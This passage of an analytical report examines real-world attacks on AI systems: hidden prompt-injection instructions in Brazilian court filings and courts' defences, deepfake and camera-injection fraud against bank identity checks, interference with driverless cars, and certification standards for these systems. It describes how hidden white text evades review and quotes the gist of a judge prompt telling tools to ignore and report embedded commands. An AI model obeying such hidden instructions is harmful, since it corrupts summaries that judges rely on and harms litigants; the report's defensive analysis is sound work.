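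On 1 October, Maia (2026) reported in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* that Supreme Court justice Moraes had fined a lawyer R$5,000 for using prompt injection. The lawyer's client was accused over the 8 January 2023 attacks on government buildings in Brasília. According to Band's *Moraes multa advogado de réu do 8/1 em R$ 5 mil*, the command was aimed at the court's AI systems. In November, another report described a Supreme Court fine over an instruction in small letters.

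### How many go unnoticed

These cases show that some lawyers and litigants are willing to hide instructions in filings and that courts sometimes catch them, but not how often the attempts succeed. Ten detected filings could mean that courts caught all of ten attempts, or 1 per cent of 1,000.

The detected cases are also likely to be those in which the instructions were poorly hidden. Sagin calls white text on a white background the simplest and best-documented way to hide an instruction. Anyone can expose it by copying the whole page into a plain text editor. In *Elliott* it also left a visible gap, whereas an instruction phrased as ordinary argument would not leave one.

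Successful attacks are also hard to confirm because, as CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) warns, a summary can look impartial even though a hidden instruction has contaminated it. A judge who relied on it would have no reason to investigate, and the losing party might never learn that the court had used a summary. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that no attack has succeeded. It is still some evidence, because many courts now know what to look for and losing parties have a strong incentive to check the winner's filings.

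Employers have better data than courts on how common hidden text is. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* cites a study of nearly 200,000 résumés, about 1 per cent of which contained hidden text meant to influence screening software. More than 90 per cent of these insertions were false or copied information, such as invented skills, rather than commands. If litigants behave similarly, a filter that looks only for commands will miss most of the text they hide.

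Brazil could run a similar study using Codex, its national repository, which held about 3.6 billion court documents as plain text by 2023. A search could find sentences addressed to an AI, but finding hidden facts would require the original files, because plain text does not record which words were white. Sagin's claim that any future audit of Codex would easily find hidden instructions is therefore too optimistic.

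A random sample would be enough to start with. If researchers checked 30,000 original petitions and found no hidden text, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one petition in 10,000 contained hidden text that their method could detect. If they found some, they could test whether it changed the court tool's summaries.

### How courts and the bar responded

Brazilian courts had begun preparing for hidden instructions before the Pará ruling. The state court in Rondônia issued a technical note on them in 2025. A week before the ruling, CIJMG, a research centre within the Minas Gerais state courts, issued *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), which advised the state's judges to treat hidden instructions as bad-faith litigation and possibly as the crime of procedural fraud. Because a contempt-type fine requires a prior warning, it suggested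 that judges first ask the party whether the petition contains hidden instructions.

CIJMG also supplied a prompt for judges to give their own AI tools. It tells the tool to ignore any commands in the case file and report them, then to draft a section that condemns the party responsible, sets the fine at the maximum and refers the matter to the bar and prosecutors. Asking the tool to draft this section is a mistake, because the same guide says that judges should never let AI weigh evidence or decide the merits, and because a party may have filed someone else's document without knowing what it contained. The instruction to ignore and report commands may help, but only if the model follows it rather than the attacker's.

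In June, CNJ asked courts throughout the country to separate visible text from suspicious text before a model reads a filing. It also asked them to keep the suspicious text, record where it came from and note the discovery in the case file, so that the parties know. CIJMG had suggested filters that remove hidden text. CNJ's approach is better, because silent removal would protect the summary but destroy the evidence of who tried to manipulate it and make it impossible to count attempts. CNJ left the choice of sanction to individual judges.

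For each incident, CNJ recommended saving the document, the model version, the court's own instructions and the input and output logs. With these records, a court could repeat the run under controlled conditions and check whether the hidden text had changed the output. CNJ also proposed a national inventory that would record each tool's exposure to such attacks and its history of security tests.

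CNJ recommended introducing the measures in phases, starting with the most exposed systems, because requiring everything at once might lead courts to adopt the measures formally without putting them into practice. Sagin found in May that court systems generally had no documented filter for hidden text and relied mainly on human review, logs and training. In July, the state court in Acre adopted the Minas Gerais guide and a federal court's security protocol, according to TJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026). There seems to be no public count of the courts that now scan every filing.

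Scanning for hidden text also produces false alarms. Bush and Gray point out that scanned documents and files made accessible to blind readers can contain invisible text for legitimate reasons. A flag should therefore prompt a question, as in São Paulo, rather than an automatic fine.

In the strongest reported response from a bar, Rondônia's state bar provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for hidden commands in a petition, subject to approval by its council (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026). The bar acted on a published court decision, without waiting for the court's formal notice.

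Suspension probably deters lawyers more than fines do, because a lawyer who might lose the right to practise has much more at stake. Suppose a court has a one in ten chance of detecting a hidden instruction and fines the lawyer 10 per cent of the claim if it does. The expected fine is 1 per cent of the claim. If lawyer and client shared the gains and losses, an undetected instruction would need to raise the chance of winning by only slightly more than one percentage point to cover the expected fine.

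According to Bush and Gray, professional rules on candour and fairness in the United States already cover lawyers who hide instructions, but do not bind people who represent themselves. They added that lawyers who fail to screen incoming documents for hidden text may breach their duty of competence. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* advised litigators to inspect both their own filings and their opponents', because courts do not always disclose whether they use AI to review briefs. The Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros listed courts' duty of transparency among its questions for a formal opinion. If courts disclosed which AI tools they use on filings and for what purpose, nobody could claim to need a hidden instruction to find out whether a court uses AI.

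## Fraud and interference recorded outside the laboratory

A bank that opens an account for an impostor often finds out, because money goes missing or the real person receives a letter about the account. Police and prosecutors have therefore documented some frauds against identity checks in detail, although nobody has a reliable count of them. Interference in court decisions can be harder to discover, since a court may never learn that a hidden instruction changed a summary.

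### 47 accounts at ABN AMRO

In June 2026, the Amsterdam district court convicted a man of opening accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that he opened 47 accounts and that the fraud went on for months.

ABN AMRO asked applicants for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. According to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), a man got past the bank's face recognition software with doctored images of his own face. Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advert for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their passport or identity card when asked.

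The bank began to investigate after one application combined a woman's identity document with a man's selfie. Reports of the trial do not say whether software or an employee noticed this. The discovery depended on a careless mistake, and the fraud might have lasted longer if the man had used only men's documents.

iProov (2026), a company that sells face checks and uses the case in its marketing, adds that border police found debit cards and PINs for several of the accounts in the man's car. They also found dozens of fake identity documents, and chat logs in which he had asked ChatGPT how to get around the bank's security. In court he denied knowing about the deepfakes and said that someone else had made them by controlling his computer remotely.

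The court sentenced the man to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, for defrauding ABN Amro with deepfakes, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). It also ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000. This amount, about €280 per account, covers only the bank's own loss. Criminals used the accounts for helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for a bank and persuades a customer to transfer money. Prosecutors also linked cash deposits to money laundering.

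In this case, edited selfies repeatedly passed a large bank's check. The attack acceptance rate is unknown because the number of refused applications is not public. The man's 47 successes could have come from 50 attempts or 5,000.

Two years earlier, in April 2024, a Dutch MP asked the finance minister about a newspaper report that hackers were copying people's faces to empty their bank accounts. The minister replied in May that the incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank, according to *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën* (De Vree and Van Weyenberg, 2024). That incident involved existing accounts, so it was an attack on authentication, whereas the ABN AMRO fraud attacked identity proofing, where the bank has only the document to compare the face with.

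### Digital certificates and tax invoices

In August 2026, Spanish police arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people in order to obtain digital certificates. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that he used face-changing software during live video checks, along with forged documents and a lighting rig that imitated the documents' security features. He also had more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices. The software failed for a moment, and his real face appeared on camera.

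The number of successful attempts is not public, and neither is any loss. He made 38 attempts using the identities of 30 people, so he must have tried at least 22 of the identities only once. A limit on attempts per person would therefore hardly have slowed him down.

This case is important because the target was a digital certificate, which links a person's name to a cryptographic key. Signatures made with that key have legal force in Spain and other EU countries. An impostor who obtains a certificate in a victim's name could make mathematically valid signatures in that name without breaking any cryptography, because the error happened when the company issued the certificate.

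Shanghai prosecutors described a more lucrative fraud in 2021. Two people bought photographs and personal details, turned the photographs into videos of moving faces, and fed the videos into a tax service's identity check through a modified phone. This media injection worked, and they registered shell companies and issued false tax invoices with a face value of about 500 million yuan ($76 million). The actual loss would have been smaller, since buyers of such invoices reduce their tax by a fraction of the face value.

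### When the deepfake deceives a person

The largest losses involve a different kind of deception, one aimed at people. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reported in October that fraudsters used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from the bank Fideuram. The loss is thousands of times the compensation in the ABN AMRO case, but it is almost no evidence of how well a liveness check or face matcher works.

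Many frauds deceive both software and people. At ABN AMRO, fraudsters used fake selfies to get past the software and open accounts, and callers then tricked customers into paying money into those accounts. A fraudster can also persuade a real customer to complete an identity check with their own face and passport. Even a perfect liveness check and a perfect face matcher would accept that customer. Statistics on "deepfake fraud" that include all these cases are a poor basis for choosing identity software.

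### What a 165 per cent rise in detections means

Entrust, which sells identity checks to banks and other businesses, publishes the best-known annual figures. It reported in November 2026 that deepfake detections had risen 165 per cent in a year, according to CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026), an AI-assisted article that relays a report by Help Net Security.

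The number of detections depends on three things. If *N* is the number of checks, *p* the share of them that involve a deepfake, and *d* the share of those deepfakes that the software detects, then

detections = *N* × *p* × *d*.

A rise in any of the three increases the count. The table uses invented numbers to show how different events could produce roughly the same headline.

| | Checks | Checks involving a deepfake | Deepfakes detected | Detections | Deepfakes missed |
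|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 0.1% | 40% | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Second year, more attacks | 10 million | 0.265% | 40% | 10,600 | 15,900 |
| Second year, more customers and a better detector | 15 million | 0.1% | 70% | 10,500 | 4,500 |
| Second year, many more attacks and better fakes | 10 million | 0.53% | 20% | 10,600 | 42,400 |

A bank cares most about the last column, which ranges from 4,500 to 42,400 although the number of detections hardly changes. Entrust cannot work out those figures from its own detections. It could learn about some missed deepfakes later if its customers investigate losses and report back. The detections also include false alarms, which would occur even if no fraudster used deepfakes.

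CyberSec24 also reports a 42 per cent rise in the fraud rate that Entrust detected through device intelligence, which looks for signs such as software imitating a phone. A rate is more informative than a count because it accounts for growth in the number of checks, but it still depends on how good the detection is.

Entrust's reports are difficult to compare from year to year because the company keeps changing the headline measure. The 2024 figure, reported in Biometric Update's *Deepfake attacks now occur every five minutes, Entrust report warns*, amounts to about 105,000 attacks a year, which could be a large or small share of the checks Entrust ran. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) instead linked deepfakes to one in five biometric fraud attempts. That share could rise even if the number of deepfakes didn't, because fraudsters had stopped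 using printed photos. Entrust (2026) also announced in November a twentyfold rise in "sophisticated" document fraud and a tripling of "advanced" document fraud, categories that are hard for an outsider to tell apart.

Entrust and its competitors have a commercial interest in alarming numbers. They also see more attempted fraud than any university or police force does, and they may well be right that attacks are increasing. But a customer can't verify the claim without knowing how many identity checks the company ran, how it defines a deepfake and whether its detector changed during the year.

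### Where the growth in Shufti's forecast comes from

Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports a projection by Shufti, a rival of Entrust, of a 495 per cent rise over 2025, with a breakdown by type. In the table, all deepfake fraud in 2025 counts as 100.

| Type | 2025 | Projected growth | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly synthetic faces | 42.3 | 73% | 73 |
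| AI-made documents | 11.9 | 3,892% | 475 |
| Live video deepfakes and face swaps | 45.7 | not given | about 47 |
| Total | 100 | 495% | 595 |

The 2026 figure for live video and face swaps is the total minus the other two types. By Shufti's numbers, allowing for rounding, these attacks would barely grow. About 94 per cent of the projected increase comes from AI-made documents, which started from a small base. Part of their fortyfold increase could be due to a new or improved document detector, or to better image generators. A bank that responded to the headline by buying a better liveness check would not have strengthened its document checks, where most of the increase is projected.

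Rival companies also report different fraud rates. According to Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026), fraud made up 22.49 per cent of cryptocurrency firms' identity checks in the first half of 2026. Black Hat MEA's *Why identity protection has to level up in 2026* cites earlier Entrust data that put the rate at 6.6 per cent for some exchanges, the highest in financial services. The two companies have different customers and measured different periods, and they may also define fraud differently. Singal's *Beyond 'deepfake'* (2026) reports that in September the identity company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo published a taxonomy meant to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud. If companies adopted it, their counts would at least use the same definitions.

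### A survey in which 91 per cent said yes

Surveys of managers produce even larger numbers. In Entrust's *Nine in 10 Organizations Hit by Workforce Identity Fraud or Near Miss* (2026), 91 per cent of IT and security leaders said their organisation had experienced workforce identity fraud or a near miss in the past two years. Such fraud includes using a false identity to get hired.

The words "or a near miss" make the result almost inevitable. If an organisation has a one in ten chance of a near miss each month, the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92 per cent. A company that caught one fake applicant and lost nothing counts the same as one that hired ten. Nearly half of the organisations were not measuring the risk, so many answers must have been based on memory or impressions.

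Another survey, by the voice security company Pindrop, found that 93 per cent of leaders feared they were unprepared for deepfakes, according to McConvey's *Deepfakes are overwhelming businesses unprepared to deal with AI threat* (2026). It measured managers' fears, and presumably demand for Pindrop's products, but not attacks.

### Official figures and the tools on offer

Central banks have no product to sell, and their fraud figures count money that actually moved. DNB's *More fraud in payments in 2025* (2026), the Dutch central bank's first such publication, covers bank transfers, card payments and cash withdrawals. Fraudulent transactions rose by 30 per cent in 2025 to about 658,000, and their value rose by 22 per cent to €198 million, an average of about €300. Fraud was still a small share of all payments.

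These figures neither confirm nor contradict Entrust's, because they cover one country and an earlier year and don't separate out deepfakes. They also count payments, so opening an account with a false face would not appear in them, although a victim's transfer to that account might. If deepfakes played a part in 2 per cent of fraudulent payments, a rise of 165 per cent in those cases would increase total fraud by only 3.3 per cent. The official figures do show that Dutch payment fraud as a whole did not grow at anything near the rates in the vendors' headlines.

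Fraudsters can buy tools for swapping faces and for injecting video into a phone or computer's camera feed. For the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), researchers collected 17 face-swapping tools and eight camera-injection tools from darknet forums, Telegram channels and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025.

Only five of the 17 face-swapping tools could work in real time, and only three of those could send their output to a virtual camera, which other software treats as a real one. Six preserved natural expressions well, and two had improved blending for poor light. The injection tools cost up to about $3,000. Most had trouble keeping video in time with random prompts, such as a request to blink, and seemed unlikely to reliably beat modern identity checks. They worked better against browser-based checks than against those built into an app with its own integrity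 checks.

The study's executive summary is more alarming than this evidence. It says that some tools can already impersonate people in real time well enough to undermine digital identity checks, but the findings on face swapping come from the tools' own websites and documentation, not from tests, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate. However, the sample is now more than 18 months old, and generators have improved a great deal since it was collected.

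The study relies on vendors' counts to show that injection attacks are growing. iProov reported a 783 per cent rise in 2024, and Jumio reported an 88 per cent rise in 2025. The study also rated manipulated still images as the lowest immediate risk to liveness checks that ask the user to respond. But a fraudster needs only a tool that beats the check a particular bank uses, and doctored selfies were enough to open 47 accounts at ABN AMRO.

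### Cones, blockades and mass orders

Interference with driverless cars has been much cruder. In the summer of 2023, an activist group called Safe Street Rebel discovered that putting a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless car in San Francisco would immobilise it until someone took the cone away. The group opposed the expansion of Waymo and Cruise, the two companies then running driverless car services in the city, and posted videos encouraging others to use cones in the same way.

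The activists exploited the car's cautious behaviour. The cone was really there, and an unexplained object on the bonnet is a good reason for a car to stop. More accurate perception would not have changed the car's response, so this was not an adversarial example in any useful sense.

People can also stop a driverless car by standing in front of it. In 2024, men in San Francisco blocked a Waymo car and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. The car stayed where it was because they were in its way, and she could not drive it herself. Others have attacked the vehicles. A crowd burned an empty Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, and people set several more on fire during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025.

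In July 2025, about 50 people ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at once. The organiser called it a denial-of-service attack, a term for overloading a website with requests. The software treated every order as genuine, and Waymo suspended pick-ups nearby. In a more serious attack in Moscow in September 2022, attackers used false orders to send dozens of Yandex taxis to one address. This caused a traffic jam, and the taxis got stuck even though they had human drivers.

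Up to the end of 2025, there were no widely reported cases of an intruder taking control of a driverless fleet through the operator's remote systems. But when a power cut in San Francisco that December knocked out traffic lights, Waymo's driverless cars sent so many requests for confirmation that remote staff could not keep up, and some cars stopped in the road. An attacker who could trigger enough requests might stop cars in the same way without breaking into the operator's systems.

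No widely reported incident in that period involved an adversarial pattern used against a car on a public road outside research. However, the public record would miss many attempts, including failed ones. Police who found stickers on a stop sign would probably treat them as graffiti, and a company whose car misread the sign might record an ordinary perception error. US federal rules require companies to report certain crashes, but not incidents in which a car stops for a cone or misreads a sign without hitting anything.

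### Who gains from a wrong answer

Still, the contrast with identity fraud is probably real, because the incentives are very different. If a fraudulent account is worth *V* to a criminal, each attempt costs *c*, and a share *a* of attempts succeed, the criminal makes money on average whenever *aV* > *c*. For example, if an account brings in €300 and 2 per cent of attempts succeed, software that submits applications for less than €6 each will make a profit on average.

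Fraudsters also target the stage that offers the larger reward. According to Black Hat MEA's summary of Entrust's data, 67 per cent of attacks on cryptocurrency firms came when customers signed up, because many firms pay a bonus for joining. In payments, where an established account is worth more than a new one, 82 per cent of fraud came after sign-up. A firm can therefore reduce *V* without improving its software, for instance by delaying the bonus or limiting what a new account can do in its first weeks.

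Confusing a driverless car earns no money. Someone who hides a stop sign can't choose which car will pass next and gains nothing if it crashes. The people who interfered with driverless cars wanted publicity, amusement or a way to express anger. A traffic cone suits those purposes better than a printed pattern because it is cheap, works on the first try and looks good on video.

Some people could benefit from fooling a self-driving car. A robber might want to stop one with a passenger inside, but could do so by standing in front of it. A driver might stage a collision to claim on the operator's insurance, but the car's cameras would record it. Someone who wanted to injure a particular person might be willing to spend weeks designing a pattern to mislead the cameras of cars on that person's route. Money would be a stronger motive for breaking into an operator's systems, because an intruder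 who could stop a thousand cars at once could demand a ransom without fooling any cameras.

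## What certification and approval rules require to be shown

A bank must choose a liveness check, and a regulator must approve a car, before anyone knows how either product will perform against real attackers. The bank and the regulator both rely on the maker's documents and on tests designed in advance. Most of these methods come from conventional engineering, and only some work for learned models.

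### Verifying a password limit and a liveness check

Suppose a banking app must lock an account after three wrong passwords. Engineers record this as a numbered requirement, and a tester writes a test with the same number that enters three wrong passwords, then the right one, and checks that the app refuses it. The numbers let an auditor trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. In a code review, a colleague reads the program and may notice that closing the app resets the count. Penetration testers, hired to attack the app, look for weaknesses that no requirement covers. When any of these checks finds a flaw, a programmer can usually correct the few lines responsible and rerun all the tests.

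Engineers can still write the requirement "reject copies of a face" for a learned liveness check and attach a test to it. But no particular lines of code implement that requirement, and a reviewer who opens the model finds only arithmetic and millions of learned numbers. Of the methods used to check conventional software, penetration testing works best on a learned model, because an attacker does not need a specification to get in. If a tester succeeds with a silicone mask, though, the developer has to retrain the model, which may also change how it classifies real faces and other kinds of fakes.

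Makers of machinery and cars also use functional safety levels, which set the required precautions according to how much harm a failure could do. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argued that learned models fit this scheme badly. At the strictest level of the general standard, IEC 61508, a safety function may fail only once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Learned classifiers had typical error rates of one in 10 to one in 1,000, which is 10 to 10,000 times too high.

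The comparison is loose because the standard applies those targets only to random hardware faults, such as a chip burning out. For software, it prescribes methods instead of targets and has no measure of how well those methods work, so engineers cannot show that a new method for learned models is as good as the old ones for ordinary code.

Adler and Klaes recommended assurance cases, in which the maker sets out a claim, the evidence for it and every assumption the argument needs. One of their examples is an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The claim that it always detects them depends on their body heat being visible, so the maker may have to restrict what workers wear. An auditor can then challenge that assumption. Similarly, a carmaker might have to defend the assumption that nobody has tampered with road signs.

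### NIST's pass marks for remote identity checks

Temoshok and colleagues set numerical limits for the companies that carry out identity proofing for US federal agencies. Other organisations can adopt them voluntarily.

| Check | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison | At most 1 stranger in 10,000 | At most 1 genuine user in 100 |
| Presentation attacks, whole system (IAPAR) | Under 7% of attacks | No separate limit |
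| Inspection of document images | At most 10% of forgeries | At most 10% of genuine documents |
| Media injection | No limit | No limit |

The limit for documents is the most lenient. Incode's system accepted 13.79 per cent of fakes in the DHS test, which is over the limit, but a system could accept ten times as many fakes as Microblink's and still pass. NIST requires independent laboratories to test face software but only recommends this for document software. Providers must publish the results of both kinds of test.

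The 10 per cent limit does not apply when the provider checks a document cryptographically, such as by reading the signed data on a passport's chip. This exemption makes sense because a forger would have to produce a valid signature, and testing a sample of printed fakes would not measure how hard that is. A genuine passport with a morphed photo would still pass this check.

No group defined by sex, age or skin tone may have an error rate more than 25 per cent above that of the whole population, so a provider also cannot use a good average to hide poor results for one group. For example, if the overall false match rate is one in 10,000, the rate for people over 60 may not exceed one in 8,000. The provider must use the same match threshold for everyone.

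NIST's rules on media injection specify the precautions providers must take, but not how well those precautions must work. Providers must look for signs that the pictures did not come from a real camera, such as software imitating a phone, and must examine all submitted media for signs of forgery. In a live video interview, staff must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face. Providers must test their forgery detectors on available fakes, record how many the detectors miss and disclose this to client organisations on request. A detector that missed 60 per cent of the fakes could satisfy that rule if the provider recorded and disclosed the figure.

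NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* explains that the guidelines address a forged licence or false video regardless of the tool that made it, and do not treat AI as a separate type of threat. This keeps the rules from going out of date with each new generator, but it lets the provider choose which generators to test.

Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* describes how the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, turned NIST's 2025 guidelines into criteria that an assessor can check. Kantara published the criteria for identity proofing in March 2026. Companies certified under the previous version, which had no injection requirements, can wait until their next three-yearly assessment to meet the new criteria, so a company that passed in early 2026 could hold an old certificate until 2029.

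### What a laboratory does to certify a face check

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, defines how to run the tests and report rates such as APCER and IAPAR, but it does not set pass marks. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, sets its own in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which include a certificate for software that compares a selfie with an identity document.

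An accredited laboratory attacks the software with 14 types of fake, using the faces of 15 people. The software may accept at most 7 per cent of the fakes of any one type and 4 per cent of all fakes together. If the laboratory made ten attempts with each type on each person, the software could accept ten of the 150 fakes of one type and still pass. It could do the same for eight of the 14 types if it stopped every fake of the other six.

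The laboratory tests false matches between strangers against much looser limits than NIST's one in 10,000. At the lower of two certificate levels, it tests 25 people and must show a rate below one in 100. At the higher level, it tests 100 people and must show a rate below one in 3,000. The vendor must document the one in 10,000 rate from its own tests.

This is a consequence of the size of the test. A group of 100 people forms 100 × 99 / 2, or 4,950, different pairs. If the true false match rate were one in 3,000 and the pairs were independent, the chance of seeing no false match at all would be

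(1 − 1/3,000)⁴⁹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.19.

A clean result gives about 80 per cent confidence, the level FIDO uses, that the true rate is lower. Confirming a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence would require testing about 180 people. A bank that needs evidence that a system meets NIST's limit should ask for a larger independent test as well as the certificate.

FIDO warns in its document that the false match rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. A pass shows that one version of the software, at one threshold setting, stopped most fakes of the listed types. It does not show whether the software would stop types invented since. FIDO certifies document checks separately, so a product with only the face certificate may be poor at recognising a forged licence.

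### Rating how hard an injection was

ISO/IEC 30107 covers only fakes that an attacker shows to the sensor. CEN, the European standards body, published the technical specification CEN/TS 18099 for media injection in November 2024. According to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, no national or international standard covered media injection before then.

CEN's method resembles penetration testing. The laboratory looks for a way to defeat the product, then rates each attack by the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge it took, and by the access it required to the product and to a sample of the victim's face or voice. The evaluation excludes cryptographic parts such as secure chips, so a product that relies on such a chip for protection needs a separate assessment of the chip.

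The specification is provisional for three years. An ISO committee is using it as the starting point for an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, on which work formally began in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, the work is expected to take three years, which would mean publication in about 2028. Andrew Hughes, a committee member who also works for the face-check company FaceTec, described a clash between biometrics specialists, who estimate how often an attack succeeds over many trials, and security specialists, who ask "did I get in or not?"

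Both measures are useful for injection. One success proves that a route exists, and if the route depends on a fault in the app, the attacker can probably use it every time. But a deepfake sent by that route may fool the liveness check on some attempts and not others, and only repeated trials can measure how often it succeeds.

### Security rules for cars

Carmakers in the EU, Japan and many other countries need approval under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers vehicle cybersecurity. The carmaker must show that it has an organised process for managing attacks, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, put defences in place and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing". The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the defences, concentrating on risks that the carmaker's own assessment rated high. After approval, the carmaker must report at least once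 a year on new attacks and whether its defences still work.

An annex to the regulation lists threats that every carmaker must consider. Most concern computers and communications, such as false radio messages, stolen keys and corrupted software updates. The list also includes interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and the use of a magnet to falsify a gearbox reading, but it has no entry for a patterned sticker on a stop sign. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker does not touch any component of the car. The prescribed defence against false messages is to verify their authenticity, which a car cannot do with a painted sign.

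Carmakers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could ask about altered signs. But if the carmaker rated that risk low, the authority would have little reason to include it in its sample.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane until they ask the driver to take over. It contains real pass marks. In the original text, if another vehicle cuts in at a speed *v* lower than the car's own, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact exceeds

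*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

with *v* in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to begin braking and then assumes deceleration at 6 metres per second squared. For a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. An inspector can test this on a track with an ordinary vehicle, but the result does not show what would happen if a mirror or a laser hid that vehicle from the lidar. For protection against attacks, the regulation relies on compliance with Regulation 155.

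Several voluntary standards help carmakers produce the evidence. ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to analyse threats and manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed chip or a programming error, and grades each hazard by its severity, how often the driving situation arises and whether the driver could control it. How often a situation arises means little against an attacker, who can create a rare one on purpose. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera that cannot detect a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the safety analysis of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Under it, developers have to set requirements for a model and its training data, then argue from evidence that the model meets them.

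None of these regulations and standards appears to prescribe a pass-or-fail test against adversarial examples. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/SAE 21434 clearly covers the sticker on a stop sign. The sticker exploits a limitation of the car's perception, which is the subject of ISO 21448, but that standard excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers threats but concentrates on the vehicle's electronics, and the carmaker decides whether a sticker belongs in the analysis.

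### The UN's 2026 rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they take two legal forms. UN Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, and those countries will accept one another's approvals. A parallel global technical regulation is a template for the United States, China, Canada and others. Each of those countries must then decide what to carry into its own law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

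Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. With the 62 parties reported in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, blocking it would take 13 objections. This is unlikely, since the June vote was unanimous, and the secretary of the responsible working party expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has set EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

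Under the new UN rules, a carmaker must present a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. After approval, the carmaker must monitor the cars and report significant safety events. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that the drafters chose to rely more on these requirements than on strict tests and pass marks. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also found no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

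The rules also require cybersecurity measures. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes these measures as consistent with Regulation 155, so they probably share that regulation's gap on altered road signs.

A safety case could nevertheless cover such attacks. The carmaker has to deal with reasonably foreseeable conditions, and after eight years of published experiments it would struggle to argue that a doctored stop sign is unforeseeable. A careful human driver would also stop at most of those signs. How firmly authorities insist on this coverage may depend on a guidance document that was still a draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), with a revised version due in September.

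### Rules for AI in courts

The EU AI Act comes closest to naming the attacks described here. It requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. High-risk systems include AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, but not AI used for purely administrative tasks such as anonymising judgments.

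Of the three settings, this duty applies mainly in courts. The Act's high-risk biometrics category excludes software that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be, so most selfie checks fall outside it. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for cars to vehicle law.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list. The developer of a court tool will then assess its own compliance, with no outside laboratory. The Act sets no maximum success rate for attacks. It also exempts systems that only perform a preparatory task and pose no significant risk, an exemption the supplier of a summarising tool might try to claim. It is unclear whether the general duty to resist "unauthorised third parties" covers a lawyer who hides an instruction in a petition, since the lawyer is entitled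 to file petitions.

Brazil's rules are already in force. CNJ's Resolution 615 of March 2025 prohibits systems that do not allow human review and keeps judges responsible for their decisions. It classes AI as high risk if it weighs evidence or reaches conclusions about how the law applies to the facts. Courts must assess the impact of high-risk systems and audit them regularly. Summarising documents under human supervision and drafting text that a judge directs and finalises both count as low risk. This helps explain why the courts rated most of their projects low risk.

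The classification depends on the task the court assigns to the tool and takes little account of who writes the tool's input. A summariser that reads petitions from interested parties is therefore treated more lightly than its exposure to prompt injection justifies. CNJ's technical note of June 2026 partly corrects this by recommending that courts start with their most exposed systems. But neither the resolution nor the note sets a minimum standard of resistance to hidden instructions that a tool must meet before a court may use it.

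### A minimum standard or a fixed target

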